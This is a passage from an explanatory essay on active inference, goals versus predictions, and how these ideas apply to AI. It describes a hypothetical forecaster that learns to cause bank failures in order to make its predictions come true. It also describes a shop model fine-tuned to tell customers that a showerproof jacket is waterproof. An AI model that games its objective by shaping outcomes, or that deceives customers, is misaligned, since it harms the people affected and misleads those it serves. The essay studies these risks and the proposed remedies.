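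Pezzulo, who co-wrote the active inference textbook, and his colleagues argued that the resemblance is superficial, because living things learn by acting and sensing the results. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the difference is mostly one of degree. A language model's outputs can end up in its successors' training data, but this feedback is slow because developers train a new generation only about once a year. It would be faster if developers fine-tuned models on conversations with users, and faster still if models learned continuously. Kulveit and colleagues expect faster feedback to make models more aware of themselves and give them a drive to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intends this.

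A forecaster whose forecasts affect the outcome shows how this could happen. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the forecaster sounds calm, but a 99 per cent chance if it announces that failure is nearly certain, because savers rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 would both be accurate, but the average surprise is 0.199 nats after the calm forecast and only 0.056 after the alarming one. If training rewarded the forecaster for reducing surprise through the effects of its announcements, it would learn to cause bank failures.

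The argument is weakest in assuming that training gives that credit. Training a language model to predict a fixed collection of text rewards it for fitting each text, not for anything an earlier version wrote that made the text easier to predict. Continuous learning might change this, depending on how the learning signal works. The prediction also relies on the optimistic form of the theory, in which firm expectations drive action directly. In the form with separate preferences, a model with only the mouse's matrices A, B and D would have nothing to pursue except information.

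*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes avoiding this problem by building a "Scientist AI" that isn't an agent, partly for research on how to build more capable systems safely. To reduce the risk that it becomes an agent, the paper suggests fixing its training objective independently of its interactions with the world, so that it can't improve its score by changing what happens. The paper also suggests asking it only counterfactual questions. For example, the forecaster could estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody heard the forecast, and the only accurate answer would be 0.05.

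The separation here is a design aim, and someone still has to decide what to do with the forecasts. *Separating Prediction from Goal-Seeking*, a post from March 2026, recommends a similar separation for people. It argues that people trying hard to reach a goal tend to rate bad outcomes as improbable to avoid thinking about them, and are then unprepared when they happen. The gambler who assumed success had the same problem, but the gambler's mistake came from following Bayes' rule exactly.

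### Goals as models

Others think that a theory of intelligent agents should bring goals and beliefs closer together. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) suggests replacing utility functions with *goal-models*, which are the same type of thing as an agent's model of the world but represent how it wants the world to be. For example, an architect planning a cathedral has a detailed idea of how the parts should fit together, but might be unable to say how much worse each alternative would be. A utility function would have to give every alternative a number. Ngo calls the idea "inchoate" and admits he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

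Ngo has also argued that expected utility theory is wrong to treat goals and beliefs as totally separate, because agents express both with the same concepts, and both change when the concepts do. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that goals and beliefs are the same state. If the agent that prefers red learned to distinguish scarlet from crimson, it would need new entries in both its beliefs and its preferences, but the two sets of entries could still differ.

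His own proposal also keeps goals and beliefs partly separate. He thinks active inference neglects conflict between goals, and he imagines an agent as a coalition of parts that settle their predictions through something like a betting market. He suggests they settle their values by voting, because events can show a prediction to be wrong but not a value.

One of the speakers in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, an online dialogue, goes further and argues that values and beliefs are the same type of thing. Every change of belief is then also a change of value, although the change may be too small to affect what the agent does. The speaker reasons that agents keep meeting things they have no attitude to yet, so they continue learning about the world and learning what to value together throughout life. The claim is hard to test if the changes in value needn't show in behaviour.

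Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubts that the unification achieves much. He points out that predictive processing can be extended from perception to action in several ways, and that at least one of them can reproduce expected-utility planning exactly. That version makes no new predictions about what people will do, so choosing it is a matter of taste. He also thinks the approach has too many adjustable parts, and that it should lose credit for simplicity if its simplest versions don't adequately explain motivation. The defender he was answering partly agreed, gave only a one in ten chance that Friston's explanation of where goals come from is complete, and guessed that evolution builds some goal-directed parts into the predictive machinery.

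Demski suggested an experiment to test versions of the theory that do make a distinctive prediction. An animal pushes an object towards a target while false feedback makes it think the object is further away than it is, and the experimenter then corrects the feedback. An animal that acts to make its expectations come true might push the object back to where it had thought the object was, whereas one that wants to reach the target would carry on. Demski notes that the result would be hard to interpret, since an animal might go back only to follow a familiar route.

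One simple kind of artificial agent, the *decision transformer*, already treats a goal as something to predict from. According to a reader's reply to *On Goal-Models*, it learns to predict recorded behaviour, such as games played by many different players. To make it act, someone specifies an outcome, such as a win, and the network predicts what a player who went on to win would do next. It has no reward function, and its beliefs stay fixed when the requested outcome changes.

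According to the reply, the agent also doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to bring about the requested outcome. Suppose it has learned from records of people playing the safe-or-risky gamble, where a winning gamble gives a reward of 0. If asked for a reward of 0, it will gamble every time and lose half the time, because only gamblers ever received 0 in the records. Its goal is a completely separate input, so separating goals from predictions isn't enough for good planning. An agent also has to use its predictions to work out what its actions would cause.

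### The formula and the network

Korbak and colleagues point out that a system can also produce the behaviour in their formula without fine-tuning, by leaving the starting model unchanged and discarding some of its answers. In the shop, a filter could let through every "yes" and 13.5 per cent of the true answers. Customers would then hear "yes" 76 per cent of the time, as they would from the fine-tuned model. But the starting model would still give the truth a probability of 0.7, and the shop could switch to a filter that favoured honesty, with no retraining. The filtered system has functional separation, and the formula describes it as well as it describes a single network fine-tuned on the reward.

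The formula therefore doesn't determine what happened inside the fine-tuned network. The network may still represent the fact that the jacket is only showerproof and have learned to say "yes" anyway, or it may have lost that fact. Testing it on something else that depends on the fact, as the revaluation experiments did with rats and people, would give some evidence. If a customer asks which jacket to take on a week's sailing trip, and the rewards don't favour any answer, the exponential factor is the same for every answer and cancels, so under the formula the model should answer exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

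A real network uses the same parameters to answer both questions, so training it to say "yes" to one customer might also lead it to recommend the jacket to the sailor. That would depart from the formula and suggest that fine-tuning had changed more than the answer to one question. But it would not prove that the model had a false belief about the jacket, because the model might have learned to promote the shop's products whatever it knew about them. Reliably good advice to the sailor would be clearer evidence of what the model knows, because such advice would be hard to give without some record of which jackets keep out the rain.
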